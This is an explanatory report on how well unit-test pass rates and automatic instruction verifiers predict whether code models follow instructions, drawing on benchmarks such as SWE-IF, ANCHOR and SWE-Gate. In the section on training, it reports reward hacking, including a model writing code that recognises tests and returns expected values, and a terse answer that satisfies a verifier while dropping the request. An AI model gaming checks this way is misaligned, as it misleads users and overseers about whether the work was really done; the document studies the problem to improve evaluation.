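# Do unit-test pass rates and other automatic checks predict how well AI models follow instructions?

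## What do automatic checks measure, and what is instruction following?

An automatic check is a program that marks a language model's output as pass or fail, without a human or a second model judging it. For code, the usual check is a functional test, which runs the model's code and compares the result with the expected one. For prose and code style, researchers write instruction verifiers, small programs that each look for one property the user asked for, such as a length of at most 200 words. AI companies and academic groups use both kinds of check to train models and to produce the scores they publish. How far a high score shows that a model follows instructions depends on which instructions are included and on what the score is meant to predict.

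### Functional tests and pass@1

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. A functional test (programmers usually say "unit test") runs the function on the list 1, 2, 3 and compares the output with 2, 3, 4. A few more tests use other lists, and the answer passes only if every test succeeds. The tests don't check how the function produces its output.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 problems of this sort by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and released them as the HumanEval benchmark. Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by how much its text resembled a reference solution. That works badly because two programs can do the same job but share little text. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation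 Tasks* that different variable names alone can distort the score. The HumanEval team found that incorrect programs from their own model often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They also argued for tests on the practical ground that human developers already use them to judge code.

The usual summary of such results is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first attempt passes all the functional tests. Models produce different answers on different tries, so a single try per task gives a noisy figure. The HumanEval team instead drew $n$ answers per task (200 in their case), counted the $c$ that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would pass:

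$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\,\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ all fail. For $k = 1$ the whole expression simplifies to $c/n$, so a task on which 50 of 200 answers pass contributes 0.25. The score depends heavily on $k$. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

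### Instruction verifiers

A functional test checks behaviour, while an instruction verifier checks some other property of the answer, usually by examining the text without running anything. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set, IFEval. It covers 25 types of instruction that a simple deterministic program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, or wrapping the whole output in JSON (a standard data format). The verifier for a word limit only counts words, so it would pass 450 repetitions of a single word as well as an essay of the same length.

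*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembles 30 coding instructions that can be checked automatically, including a maximum line length and a maximum number of branches per function. It uses rules from a linter, a tool that catches style faults, where possible. For instructions with no linter rule, it uses custom verifiers that search the text for patterns or analyse the code's syntax tree, a structured representation of the program.

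When a prompt has several constraints, researchers can report constraint satisfaction as either the share of individual constraints met or the share of answers that meet every constraint. The gap between the two grows with the number of constraints. A model that meets each of three independent constraints 80% of the time meets all three only about 51% of the time.

### Why people score and train with them

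The alternatives are slow or unreliable. Human raters cost money and disagree with one another. The common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. It can assess things a word counter can't, such as whether a letter sounds apologetic. But judges are less reliable than their raw agreement rates suggest. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing). On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers to compare, the best judge matched the benchmark's labels on 85% of items, but its kappa was only 0.51. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

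A program, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, so constraint scores have become a convenient stand-in for instruction following as a whole. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis rates models' instruction following solely by how well they satisfy the constraints in IFBench, a successor to IFEval.

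The same properties make checks attractive for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes answers to a prompt, a program marks each one, and training makes answers like the passing ones more likely. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe that gave RLVR its name, replaced that second model with a verification function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. A penalty kept the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. About half of the recipe's roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half carried IFEval-style constraints. When instruction verifiers supply the reward, the method is called IF-RLVR. For code, the reward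 usually comes from functional tests.

### What counts as following an instruction

A prompt typically has two parts. The request is the main task, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", and a constraint is a further condition on how to carry it out. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, pairs this request with the constraint that no word may appear twice. The two conflict, since a usable recipe needs to repeat words such as "the" and "mascarpone". A verifier for the constraint doesn't check whether the response fulfils the request. In an example from Yoon's team, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation when it had only the request. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the verifier passed it.

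People also have requirements that they expect an assistant to meet but never state, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) study in *Implicit Intelligence*. For example, someone who tells an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete active projects or files with no backup. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls such standards "background desiderata". Its example is a programmer who wants the answer to stay in the programming language already in use but would never think to say so.

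In the full sense, following an instruction means carrying out the request while meeting every constraint, including those the user could reasonably expect without stating them. The expectation has to be reasonable because a model can also read too much into a prompt. Askell and Carlsmith warn against this too, noting that a person who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. To deal with this problem, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each test scenario for expectations peculiar to its author, and kept only the scenarios on which both agreed. This procedure is sensible for 205 scenarios but hardly practical for every prompt in a training run.

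Many researchers use a narrower definition. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as producing a response that satisfies the constraints the user specified. Zhong and colleagues score it separately from functional correctness, so a program that doesn't work can still get a perfect score for instruction following. Zhou and colleagues narrow the definition further by counting only instructions that a program can verify, arguing that nobody can say exactly when a text has "a funny tone".

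Explicit, checkable constraints produce scores that other researchers can reproduce and failures that are hard to dispute. But the five-number answer gets full marks under this narrow definition, and no user who had asked for an explanation would give it full marks. Two studies of "instruction following" can therefore score the same answer differently without either being mistaken.

### One function, two verdicts

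A small example, simplified from one that Zhong and colleagues use, shows functional tests and instruction verifiers coming apart. A user asks for a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number and says to write it with a `for` loop. The model returns this:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The function is correct and passes a test that checks whether `fib(10)` returns 55. But it uses recursion instead of a loop, so it fails a verifier that parses the code and searches for a `for` statement.

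The user may have had a reason for asking, since this version recomputes the same values many times. It takes about 40 billion function calls to run `fib(50)`, while a loop takes fifty steps. A functional test of `fib(50)` with a time limit would have caught the problem, so the meaning of a pass depends partly on which inputs the test writer chose.

The verifier can also be wrong. If the recursive function included a `for` loop that runs once and does nothing, it would pass the syntax check but be just as slow.

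Crossing the check's verdict with the truth gives four cases. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 answers from an imaginary model:

| | Did what was asked | Did not do what was asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed the check** | 450 (correct pass) | 200 (false pass) |
| **Failed the check** | 50 (false fail) | 300 (correct fail) |

The recursive function is a false pass because it passes the functional tests without doing what the user asked. A false fail would be a loop that does what the user asked but treats 0 as the first Fibonacci number, so that `fib(10)` returns 34. The test requires 55, but the user never said where to start counting. Formatting can also cause false fails in an instruction verifier. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that ends an email with the required sentence but puts it in bold, so a plain text match misses it. They added a looser scoring rule that strips such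 formatting and ignores the first or last line, but they note that it allows some false passes. For example, an answer over its word limit can pass once the program has dropped a line.

The entries in the table depend on what the right-hand column means. Gupta and Joshi observe that we must choose what the reward is supposed to represent before we can call something an error. The recursive function is a correct pass if the question is whether the code computes Fibonacci numbers, and a false pass only if the question is whether the model did what the user said.

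For anyone reading a score, the useful quantity is the probability that an answer follows the instruction given that it passed. In the invented table that is 450 out of 650, or 69%. Studies of checks often report something else, namely how frequently the check errs on bad answers (here 200 of 500, or 40%) and on good ones (50 of 500, or 10%). Writing $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ for those two error rates, as Gupta and Joshi do, and $b$ for the share of all answers that follow the instruction, Bayes' rule connects them:

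$$P(\text{followed} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{(1-\rho^-)\,b}{(1-\rho^-)\,b + \rho^+(1-b)}$$

Because of $b$, how much a passing answer can be trusted depends on the model as well as the check. If a weaker imaginary model follows only 200 of its 1,000 instructions, and the same check has the same error rates, 180 good answers and 320 bad ones pass. A passing answer then has a 36% chance of being what the user wanted.

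### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that passing checks predicts instruction following can mean that a check ranks models correctly, that it judges a single answer correctly, or that it stays accurate after developers train a model on it. Evidence for one of these meanings is weak evidence for the others.

Ranking and judging separate easily. Here are four imaginary models on 100 tasks each, again with invented numbers, and with no false fails to keep things simple:

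| Model | Answers that pass the tests | Passing answers that also follow every instruction | Passing answers that break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 54 | 40% |
| B | 80 | 44 | 45% |
| C | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| D | 60 | 27 | 55% |

The pass rate ranks these models in the correct order, so someone could rely on it to choose between them. But any given passing answer from model A still has a 40% chance of ignoring something the user asked for.

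A check can also judge nearly every answer correctly and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model E follows 72 instructions out of 100 and model F follows 70. If the check wrongly fails three of E's good answers and makes no other mistake, it judges 197 of 200 answers correctly but gives E a score of 69 and F a score of 70. Comparing models with similar scores requires a far more accurate check than most other uses do.

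Real data show a similar split for LLM judges. Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from 14 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order under each judge, but switching judges changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. Since the responses were the same, the judges must have scored a fair number of individual answers differently.

Training makes a check less reliable than either of these uses does, because it changes the answers being checked. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who asks a model to edit some code "so the tests don't fail", and a model that finds no real fix and writes code to recognise the tests and return the expected values. Before training, perhaps one answer in a hundred does this, and the tests seem to measure well whether code works. Training on test results rewards that answer as much as an honest solution, and on problems where honest solutions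 mostly fail, it may be the only kind of answer that earns any reward. Such answers can then become so common that passing the same tests is little evidence that the code works.

Error rates measured in advance are therefore a poor guide to how a verifier will perform during training. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published rates come from fixed collections of answers, and they cite one verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against a verifier that accepted wrong numbers within a certain range around the right one. Halving that range and placing it all on one side of the right answer produced worse models, even though the verifier now accepted fewer wrong numbers.

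## Do models that pass more tests also follow instructions better?

People choosing a coding model often start with its pass rate. Several research groups have scored the same models on both pass rate and instruction following, and how well one predicts the other depends heavily on which models they include. When the models range from weak to strong, those with higher pass rates generally follow instructions better too. Pass rate is a poor guide to instruction following among the leading models, which are the ones people usually choose between.

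### The SWE-IF experiment

The most detailed comparison is SWE-IF, which Zhong and colleagues first posted in October 2025 under the title *Vibe Checker*. They drew most of their 30 instructions, called VeriCode, from more than 800 rules in the Python linter Ruff. They merged overlapping rules and dropped as too easy any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without passing fewer tests. The final set has nine instructions on style, nine on program logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on the use of libraries.

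The team then added five of these instructions to every problem in two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench (1,140 real-world programming tasks) and LiveCodeBench (1,055 contest problems). They used Claude 4 Opus to choose relevant instructions that didn't conflict for each problem. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of its choices and accepted them all. Every problem kept its original functional tests. The added instructions concern how the code is written, so a perfect model could follow all five and still pass every test.

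The team tested 31 models in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the problem and all the instructions at once. In the multi-turn setting, it first solves the problem without the instructions, then receives them one at a time and revises its code after each, and only the last version is scored.

To measure how much the instructions damage working code, the team used functional regression:

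$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the pass rate on the original problems and $S_k$ is the pass rate with $k$ instructions added. A model that drops from 50% to 45% has a regression of 10%. For instruction following, let $I_j$ be 1 if the answer passes the verifier for instruction $j$ and 0 if it fails. The task-level score for one problem is the product of these values,

$$\text{IF}_{\text{task}} = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_k$$

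which equals 1 when the answer passes all $k$ verifiers and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the average over all problems.

With five instructions in a single turn, pass rates fell by an average of just under 6% on the real-world tasks and 6.6% on the contest problems. Zhong and colleagues write that pass rates fell for all models, but their tables contain exceptions. Claude 4 Opus rose from 51.1% to 52.1% on the real-world tasks, and GPT-4o mini rose from 22.3% to 25.1% on the contest problems.

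Instruction following dropped much faster. On the real-world tasks, Claude 4 Opus satisfied a single instruction 89% of the time but all five only 47% of the time, the best single-turn result of any model. On the contest problems, GPT-5 led with 41%.

Giving the instructions one at a time raised the task-level scores by 3 to 4.5 points on the real-world tasks and by about 8 points on the contest problems. But it also broke more code, with regression on the real-world tasks averaging 9.3% after five instructions. So even with the same models, changing how the user delivers the instructions can move the two scores in opposite directions.

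### Seven leading models, ranked twice

Zhong and colleagues highlight seven leading models in their main results. The table gives each model's pass rate on the original problems and the share of problems on which it followed all five instructions in a single turn, with ranks in parentheses.

| Model | Real-world: pass rate | Real-world: followed all five | Contest: pass rate | Contest: followed all five |
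|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 mini | 52.3% (1) | 41.3% (2) | 81.0% (2) | 27.2% (5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% (2) | 35.3% (3) | 66.4% (6) | 28.5% (4) |
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% (3) | 46.8% (1) | 68.7% (5) | 35.2% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% (4) | 30.7% (5) | 85.3% (1) | 29.6% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4% (5) | 25.7% (7) | 74.5% (3) | 17.1% (6) |
| Kimi K2 | 47.2% (6) | 30.2% (6) | 63.6% (7) | 11.9% (7) |
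| GPT-5 | 46.5% (7) | 34.4% (4) | 71.5% (4) | 41.0% (1) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Going down the table, the squared differences for the real-world tasks are 1, 1, 4, 1, 4, 0 and 9. They add up to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/336 \approx 0.64$. For the contest problems they add up to 44, so $\rho \approx 0.21$.

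Zhong and colleagues don't report these two correlations, but both can be calculated from their tables. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither does.

The size of the gaps matters more to someone choosing a model. On the real-world tasks, the seven pass rates are within 6 points of one another, while the instruction-following scores span 21 points. With 1,140 tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the top four could easily change places on a different set of tasks. Choosing GPT-5 over Gemini 2.5 Flash would lower the pass rate by about one point and raise the instruction-following score by nearly nine.

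The instruction-following ranking depends on the mix of instructions. With five instructions on the real-world tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 90% of the style instructions but 52% of the documentation instructions. GPT-5 satisfied 94% of the logic instructions and 74% of the style instructions. Gemini would rank higher on a benchmark with more style instructions and fewer documentation instructions.

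### Why the range of models matters

On the contest problems, the rank correlation between pass rate and single-turn success on five instructions rises from 0.21 among the seven leaders to about 0.70 across all 24 models with usable results. Much of the increase comes from weaker models such as Claude 3 Haiku, which passed 22% of the contest problems and followed all five instructions on 10%. The team excluded seven other models because they too often failed to return a complete answer.

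The real-world tasks show no such increase. The correlation across all 31 models is 0.56, slightly below the figure for the seven leaders. All but two of the models have pass rates within nine points of one another on these tasks, so including the older models adds little range.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEvalCode*, tested a much wider range of models. They wrote 810 problems in English and the same number in Chinese, covering eight programming languages. Each problem comes with one program that tests whether the code works and another that checks whether it meets constraints such as a naming rule or a required algorithm. On the English problems, average correctness ranged from 4.9% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 43.1% for DeepSeek-R1. The rank correlation between the correctness and constraint scores is about 0.77 across the 46 distinct rows of their results.

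Near the top of that list, the order again becomes an unreliable guide to instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest correctness score but only 18.8% for instructions, while GPT-4.1 has 36.8% for correctness and 23.0% for instructions. DeepSeek-V3, an older model from the same company, also scores higher than R1 on instructions, with 21.7%. But R1 falls behind V3 mainly in PHP (6% against 24%) and shell scripts (20% against 35%), and is slightly ahead in five of the other six languages. That looks more like a quirk in how R1 writes PHP and shell code than a general weakness in following instructions. The results also contain identical rows for different models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, so some entries are probably wrong and small differences are unreliable.

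Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following constraints than at writing correct code. Their figures aren't really enough to show that, since nothing ensures that the two checks are equally hard. Several of the smallest models score higher on following instructions than on correctness.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks from real software repositories. The tasks' constraints mostly concern how the agent works, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or editing only one directory. Fixed rules check some of the constraints, and an LLM judge checks the rest. The judge agreed with a panel of engineers on 89% of sampled items. The team tested ten models, nine of them in two different scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files), for a total of 19 configurations.

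Across all 19 configurations, the pass rate on the plain tasks and the share of checklist items satisfied on the constrained tasks have a rank correlation of about 0.92. Among the eight configurations with the highest pass rates, the correlation is about 0.29. Excluding Claude Opus 4.8, which came first on both measures, lowers it to −0.06.

Some of that drop is noise, because the order of those seven pass rates is partly random. They lie within 4 points of one another, and with 358 tasks each has a standard error of about 2.5 points. But some models with similar pass rates show large differences in instruction following. In the OpenCode scaffold, GLM-5.1 passed 36.0% of the plain tasks and satisfied 60.0% of the checklist items, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 35.5% and satisfied 67.9%.

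The same model can also follow instructions better in one scaffold than in another, even when its pass rates are similar. When Zhu's team moved GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenCode to another scaffold, Cline, its pass rate on the constrained tasks barely changed (37.4% and 37.7%), but the share of checklist items it satisfied fell by 5 percentage points. A buyer therefore can't use pass rates to tell which scaffold will make the same model follow instructions better.

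Instruction-following scores are also too coarse to separate closely matched models. *Harness-IF* (2026), which tested 12 recent model builds over 2,160 runs, reports that its benchmark is better at showing broad patterns than at separating neighbouring ranks. All 12 builds had overall scores 3.6 to 7.4 points higher than their scores on rules that went against their usual habits. A model that always writes short lines will pass a line-length check even if it ignores the instruction. Some of the agreement between pass rates and instruction scores may therefore come from good coding habits.

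### Does general ability drive both scores?

The simplest explanation for the correlation is that larger and better-trained models are better at most things. A model that understands a long prompt is more likely both to solve the problem and to notice every instruction in the prompt. If this explanation is right, the pass rate is a rough measure of general ability, and it doesn't help predict which of several similarly capable models follows instructions best.

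If this explanation is right, the link should also be weaker across individual answers than across models. Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *CodeChat-Eval*. They had eight models solve 542 short programming tasks, then gave each model nine follow-up instructions, such as removing all comments or avoiding recursion. None of these instructions should change what the code does, so the team reran the original tests after every turn.

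By the last turn, pass rates had fallen by 19% to 69%, depending on the model and the task set. The share of instructions followed changed much less, and on one of the two task sets no model had a statistically significant decline. Across individual turns, passing the tests and following the instruction had a correlation of only 0.089 (the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables).

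An LLM judge decided whether the model had followed each instruction. Two of the researchers audited 100 of its verdicts and found that only 75% were right. Errors at that rate could make a real association look half as strong as it is, but even an association twice as strong as the one measured would be weak. The result fits the general-ability explanation.

*Beyond Pass@k* reports the result most favourable to the pass rate. Its benchmark pairs 1,800 coding tasks with profiles of developers' styles and reviews by 120 developers. It uses these to compute a human-centred score that combines readability, adherence to the developer's style, and ease of review. Across six model families, this score and pass@1 have a Pearson correlation of 0.92. (Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order.) If the relationship really is that strong, people who choose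 a model by its pass rate will usually also get code that other developers find pleasant to work with.

Six points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from moderate to near-perfect. The score also measures something other than instruction following. Its style component comes closest, because a style profile is somewhat like a set of standing instructions, but code can be readable without doing what the user asked for.

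The same study also suggests that the two scores don't have to rise together. Fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse code raised its human-centred score by 16 points, while pass@1 fell by only 0.01. The high correlation across the six families may therefore arise because companies with the resources to improve one quality usually improve the other too. A company that worked on only one could produce a model that doesn't fit the correlation.

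Other measures of code quality are less closely tied to pass rates. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that models with higher correctness generally made fewer errors that a static code checker could detect. But these models tended to write longer code with more complex control flow, and the number of warnings didn't consistently rise or fall with correctness. Someone who wants short functions with few branches therefore can't assume that a model with a higher pass rate will write them without being asked.

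### Pass rates and what users prefer

Zhong and colleagues also asked which score better predicts what people like. They took model ratings from the coding section of LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings rest on more than 800,000 votes. The team then mixed the two scores:

$$\text{composite} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{pass rate}$$

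IF here is the single-turn score with one added instruction. The composite ranges from the pass rate alone at $\alpha = 0$ to IF alone at $\alpha = 1$. On the real-world tasks, it correlated most strongly with the ratings at $\alpha = 0.4$ (Pearson) and $\alpha = 0.7$ (Spearman).

These weights understate the role of instruction following, because the team mixed raw percentages and the instruction scores vary about twice as much between models as the pass rates do. Instruction following contributes about 58% of the variation that the two parts bring to the composite at $\alpha = 0.4$, and about 83% at $\alpha = 0.7$.

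The published tables also allow a check on how much the mixture helps. For the 30 models with an LMArena rating, they give these correlations with the ratings on the real-world tasks:

| | Pass rate alone | Instruction following alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Spearman | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone, since the mixtures the team tried included each score by itself. The team also chose $\alpha$ on the same models they used to report the result. The best mixture beats instruction following alone by only 0.05 or 0.03, and some of that advantage would probably disappear on a new set of models. The large gap between 0.4 and 0.7 also suggests that the data don't determine the right weight.

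But the instruction score does seem to help predict the ratings even when we already know the pass rate. If we hold the pass rate constant, the instruction score still has a correlation of about 0.49 with the ratings. So among models that pass equally many tests, voters tend to prefer those that follow VeriCode's instructions more reliably. General ability could still explain part of this, because the pass rate on one benchmark is only a rough measure of it.

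On the contest problems the order reversed, and the pass rate alone predicted the ratings better than instruction following alone. Zhong and colleagues infer that users care most about instructions in everyday coding and most about correctness in competitive programming. The evidence doesn't support this, because they used the same LMArena ratings in both comparisons, with no separate votes from contest programmers. The benchmark scores and the set of models both changed. Contest pass rates run from 22% to 85%, so they separate strong models from weak ones far better than the tightly bunched real-world pass rates. That difference could produce the reversal even if every voter wanted the same thing.

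Preference is also an imprecise measure of instruction following. LMArena's voters write their own prompts, which may not contain anything like VeriCode's rules, and they may reward a clear explanation or a friendly tone. The correlation shows that models that comply with linter rules also tend to please voters, but not why.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers at work and found almost no relation between those votes and scores on test-based benchmarks. Its extension for a popular code editor shows two completions from different models, in random order, and counts the one the programmer accepts as the winner. The study gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with LMArena's coding ranking, but only 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 with three test-based benchmarks. Two of the three were BigCodeBench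 and LiveCodeBench, which SWE-IF is built on.

Chi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the type of task. Only 18% of their data concerned algorithm design, and most suggestions had to fit into the middle of existing code. Which models won depended far more on the type of task than on the programming language. Chance may also explain much of the mismatch. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.62 is not significant. Five of the ten models were also so close in strength that their order means little.

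The votes are a weak measure of how well models follow written instructions. An autocomplete tool usually has to guess what the programmer wants from the surrounding code, and half of the votes came within seven seconds, which leaves little time to test anything. The near-zero correlations are good evidence that pass rates miss much of what programmers want from autocomplete, but the comparisons that score compliance directly are more informative for people who write out their instructions.

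## How often does code that passes its tests fall short of what was asked?

Comparisons between models don't show how often code that passes its tests breaks an instruction, and few studies measure this. When a task has one stated constraint, about a third of the repairs that pass the tests break it. When a task lists about ten requirements, more than half of the passing work misses at least one. Project maintainers also apply standards that the task doesn't state. In one study, they rejected about 60% of the passing AI patches they reviewed, but also about a third of the human-written ones.

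### One stated constraint per task

Maintainers usually review proposed changes (pull requests) before accepting them, and they often ask for revisions to code that already works. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned such requests into constraints for 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. In one review it cites, a contributor to the data-validation library Pydantic had added a way to leave certain extra fields out of saved data. The feature worked, but it changed a public data structure that other programs might depend on, which a test of the feature would not catch. The reviewer suggested adding an optional parameter instead.

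To build the tasks, the team had a language model pull specific requests out of review comments. They dropped requests about naming, formatting or documentation, along with any that were too vague to test. An AI agent then looked for a place in another project where the same constraint would make sense, planted a bug there, and wrote two tests and two reference repairs. The functional test checks whether a repair fixes the bug, and the constraint test checks whether it respects the constraint. He's team kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

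| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Pass | (not required) |
| With the planted bug | Fail | (not required) |
| Bug repaired, constraint broken | Pass | Fail |
| Bug repaired, constraint met | Pass | Pass |

Fixing the bug doesn't guarantee that the code satisfies the constraint, since one repair fixes the bug but breaks the constraint. The fully correct repair shows that a model can fix the bug and satisfy the constraint together.

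One task concerns a function that saves a table in the file format of the statistics program Stata, which can't store complex numbers. With the planted bug, the function accepts a column of complex numbers without raising an error. The bug report calls for an explicit error, and the constraint adds that the error message must name the unsupported type. The functional test checks that saving such a table raises an error, and the constraint test also checks that the message contains "complex128", the type's technical name. A repair whose message only reads "unsupported data type" would pass the first test but fail the second. Someone saving a table with 200 columns would then have to work out which one caused the problem.

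The team gave four models both the bug report and the constraint, and each model tried each task once:

| Model | Repairs that passed the functional test | Of these, met the constraint | Of these, broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 67 (29.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 72 (35.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 67 (35.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 15 (53.6%) |
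| All four | 644 | 423 | 221 (34.3%) |

When GPT-5.5 fixed the bug, it met only 63% of the constraints that required the repair to cover more than the reported case, compared with 82% of those that required the code to distinguish a missing value from an empty one. A fix aimed only at the reported failure is enough to pass the functional test, but it's also the kind most likely to miss a broader requirement.

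He et al. then repeated the experiment without showing the models the constraint. 51% of the working repairs (360 of 706) satisfied it anyway, compared with 66% when the models could read it. Much of the compliance in the table would therefore have happened without any instruction.

GPT-5.4-mini also fixed 30 fewer bugs when it was told about the constraint. Its compliance rate among working repairs rose from 51% to 64%, but the number of repairs that passed both tests rose only from 110 to 120, a difference a user would barely notice. A model can therefore raise its compliance rate among passing answers partly by passing less often. With one attempt per task, some of the drop in working repairs may be chance, though chance alone would not usually produce a drop this large.

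The overall figure of one third is not an estimate for everyday programming. The agent that built the tasks rejected any location where every plausible repair would have met the constraint, which pushes the failure rate up. But each SWE-Gate task has only one constraint, while everyday requests often have several, so there are more chances to break one. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Both of SWE-Gate's tests also run the code. A test writer could add the search for "complex128" to the functional test, and the repair with the vague message would then fail. More thorough tests would therefore catch some of these failures.

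### Instructions that leave no trace in the code

Better tests of the code can't help when the instruction concerns how to do the work. If a developer tells an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it, the finished code may be identical whether the agent obeyed or not. ANCHOR, the benchmark of constrained repository tasks from the previous section, checks such instructions against the record of the agent's actions as well as its code. It turns each task's constraints into a checklist and reports four measures:

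- ACR is the share of the 2,836 single requirements that the agent met.
- CCR is the share of 600 relations between requirements that it respected. A relation can require the agent to meet several requirements together, to carry them out in a set order, or to uphold the more important one when two conflict.
- IPR is the share of all 3,436 items passed, so it equals $(2836 \cdot \text{ACR} + 600 \cdot \text{CCR})/3436$.
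- FCCR is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every item.

The table gives these measures for GPT-5.3-Codex in both scaffolds and for the model with the best results:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Cline | Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (tests passed) | 37.4% | 37.7% | 43.6% |
| ACR | 68.9% | 64.1% | 70.1% |
| CCR | 63.4% | 57.5% | 63.7% |
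| IPR | 67.9% | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| FCCR | 12.3% | 9.2% | 19.0% |

The gap in IPR between the two scaffolds comes from both single requirements (4.8 points) and relations (5.9 points).

Zhu and colleagues report completion and compliance side by side and don't say how often a single run achieved both. But their figures set a limit. Even if every run that passed the whole checklist also passed the tests, fully compliant runs couldn't make up more than FCCR divided by the completion rate:

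$$P(\text{broke at least one item} \mid \text{passed the tests}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{FCCR}}{\text{completion rate}}$$

The minimum is $1 - 19.0/43.6$, or 56%, for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.3-Codex it is 67% in OpenCode and 76% in Cline. These minimums are much higher than SWE-Gate's one third, mainly because the average task has nearly ten checklist items and missing any of them counts as a failure, whether the model leaves one command out of the final report or breaks a public interface.

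Some of the benchmark's flaws inflate the failure rate somewhat. Five engineers audited the requirements from 50 tasks and judged 6% of the requirements impossible to meet without blocking the task. With about eight single requirements per task, nearly 40% of tasks would contain an impossible one if the faulty requirements were spread at random. FCCR also counts a task as failed when the agent correctly gives up a lower-priority requirement to meet a higher-priority one. The LLM judge's mistakes mostly lower the failure rate, because when it disagreed with the engineers, it was usually too lenient. For instance, it accepted a report that covered only some of the required points.

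Agents did best on local restrictions, such as rules about dependencies (72% met) or dangerous operations (69%). They did worst on output format and reporting (41%). An agent that makes few changes will often satisfy a prohibition by accident, but it can satisfy a reporting requirement only by writing the report.

### Compliance rates that ignore the tests

Three other studies measure how well coding agents follow rules, but they count all of an agent's work, whether or not it passed any tests. Their rates show how common violations are in this wider range of work, not what share of passing code falls short.

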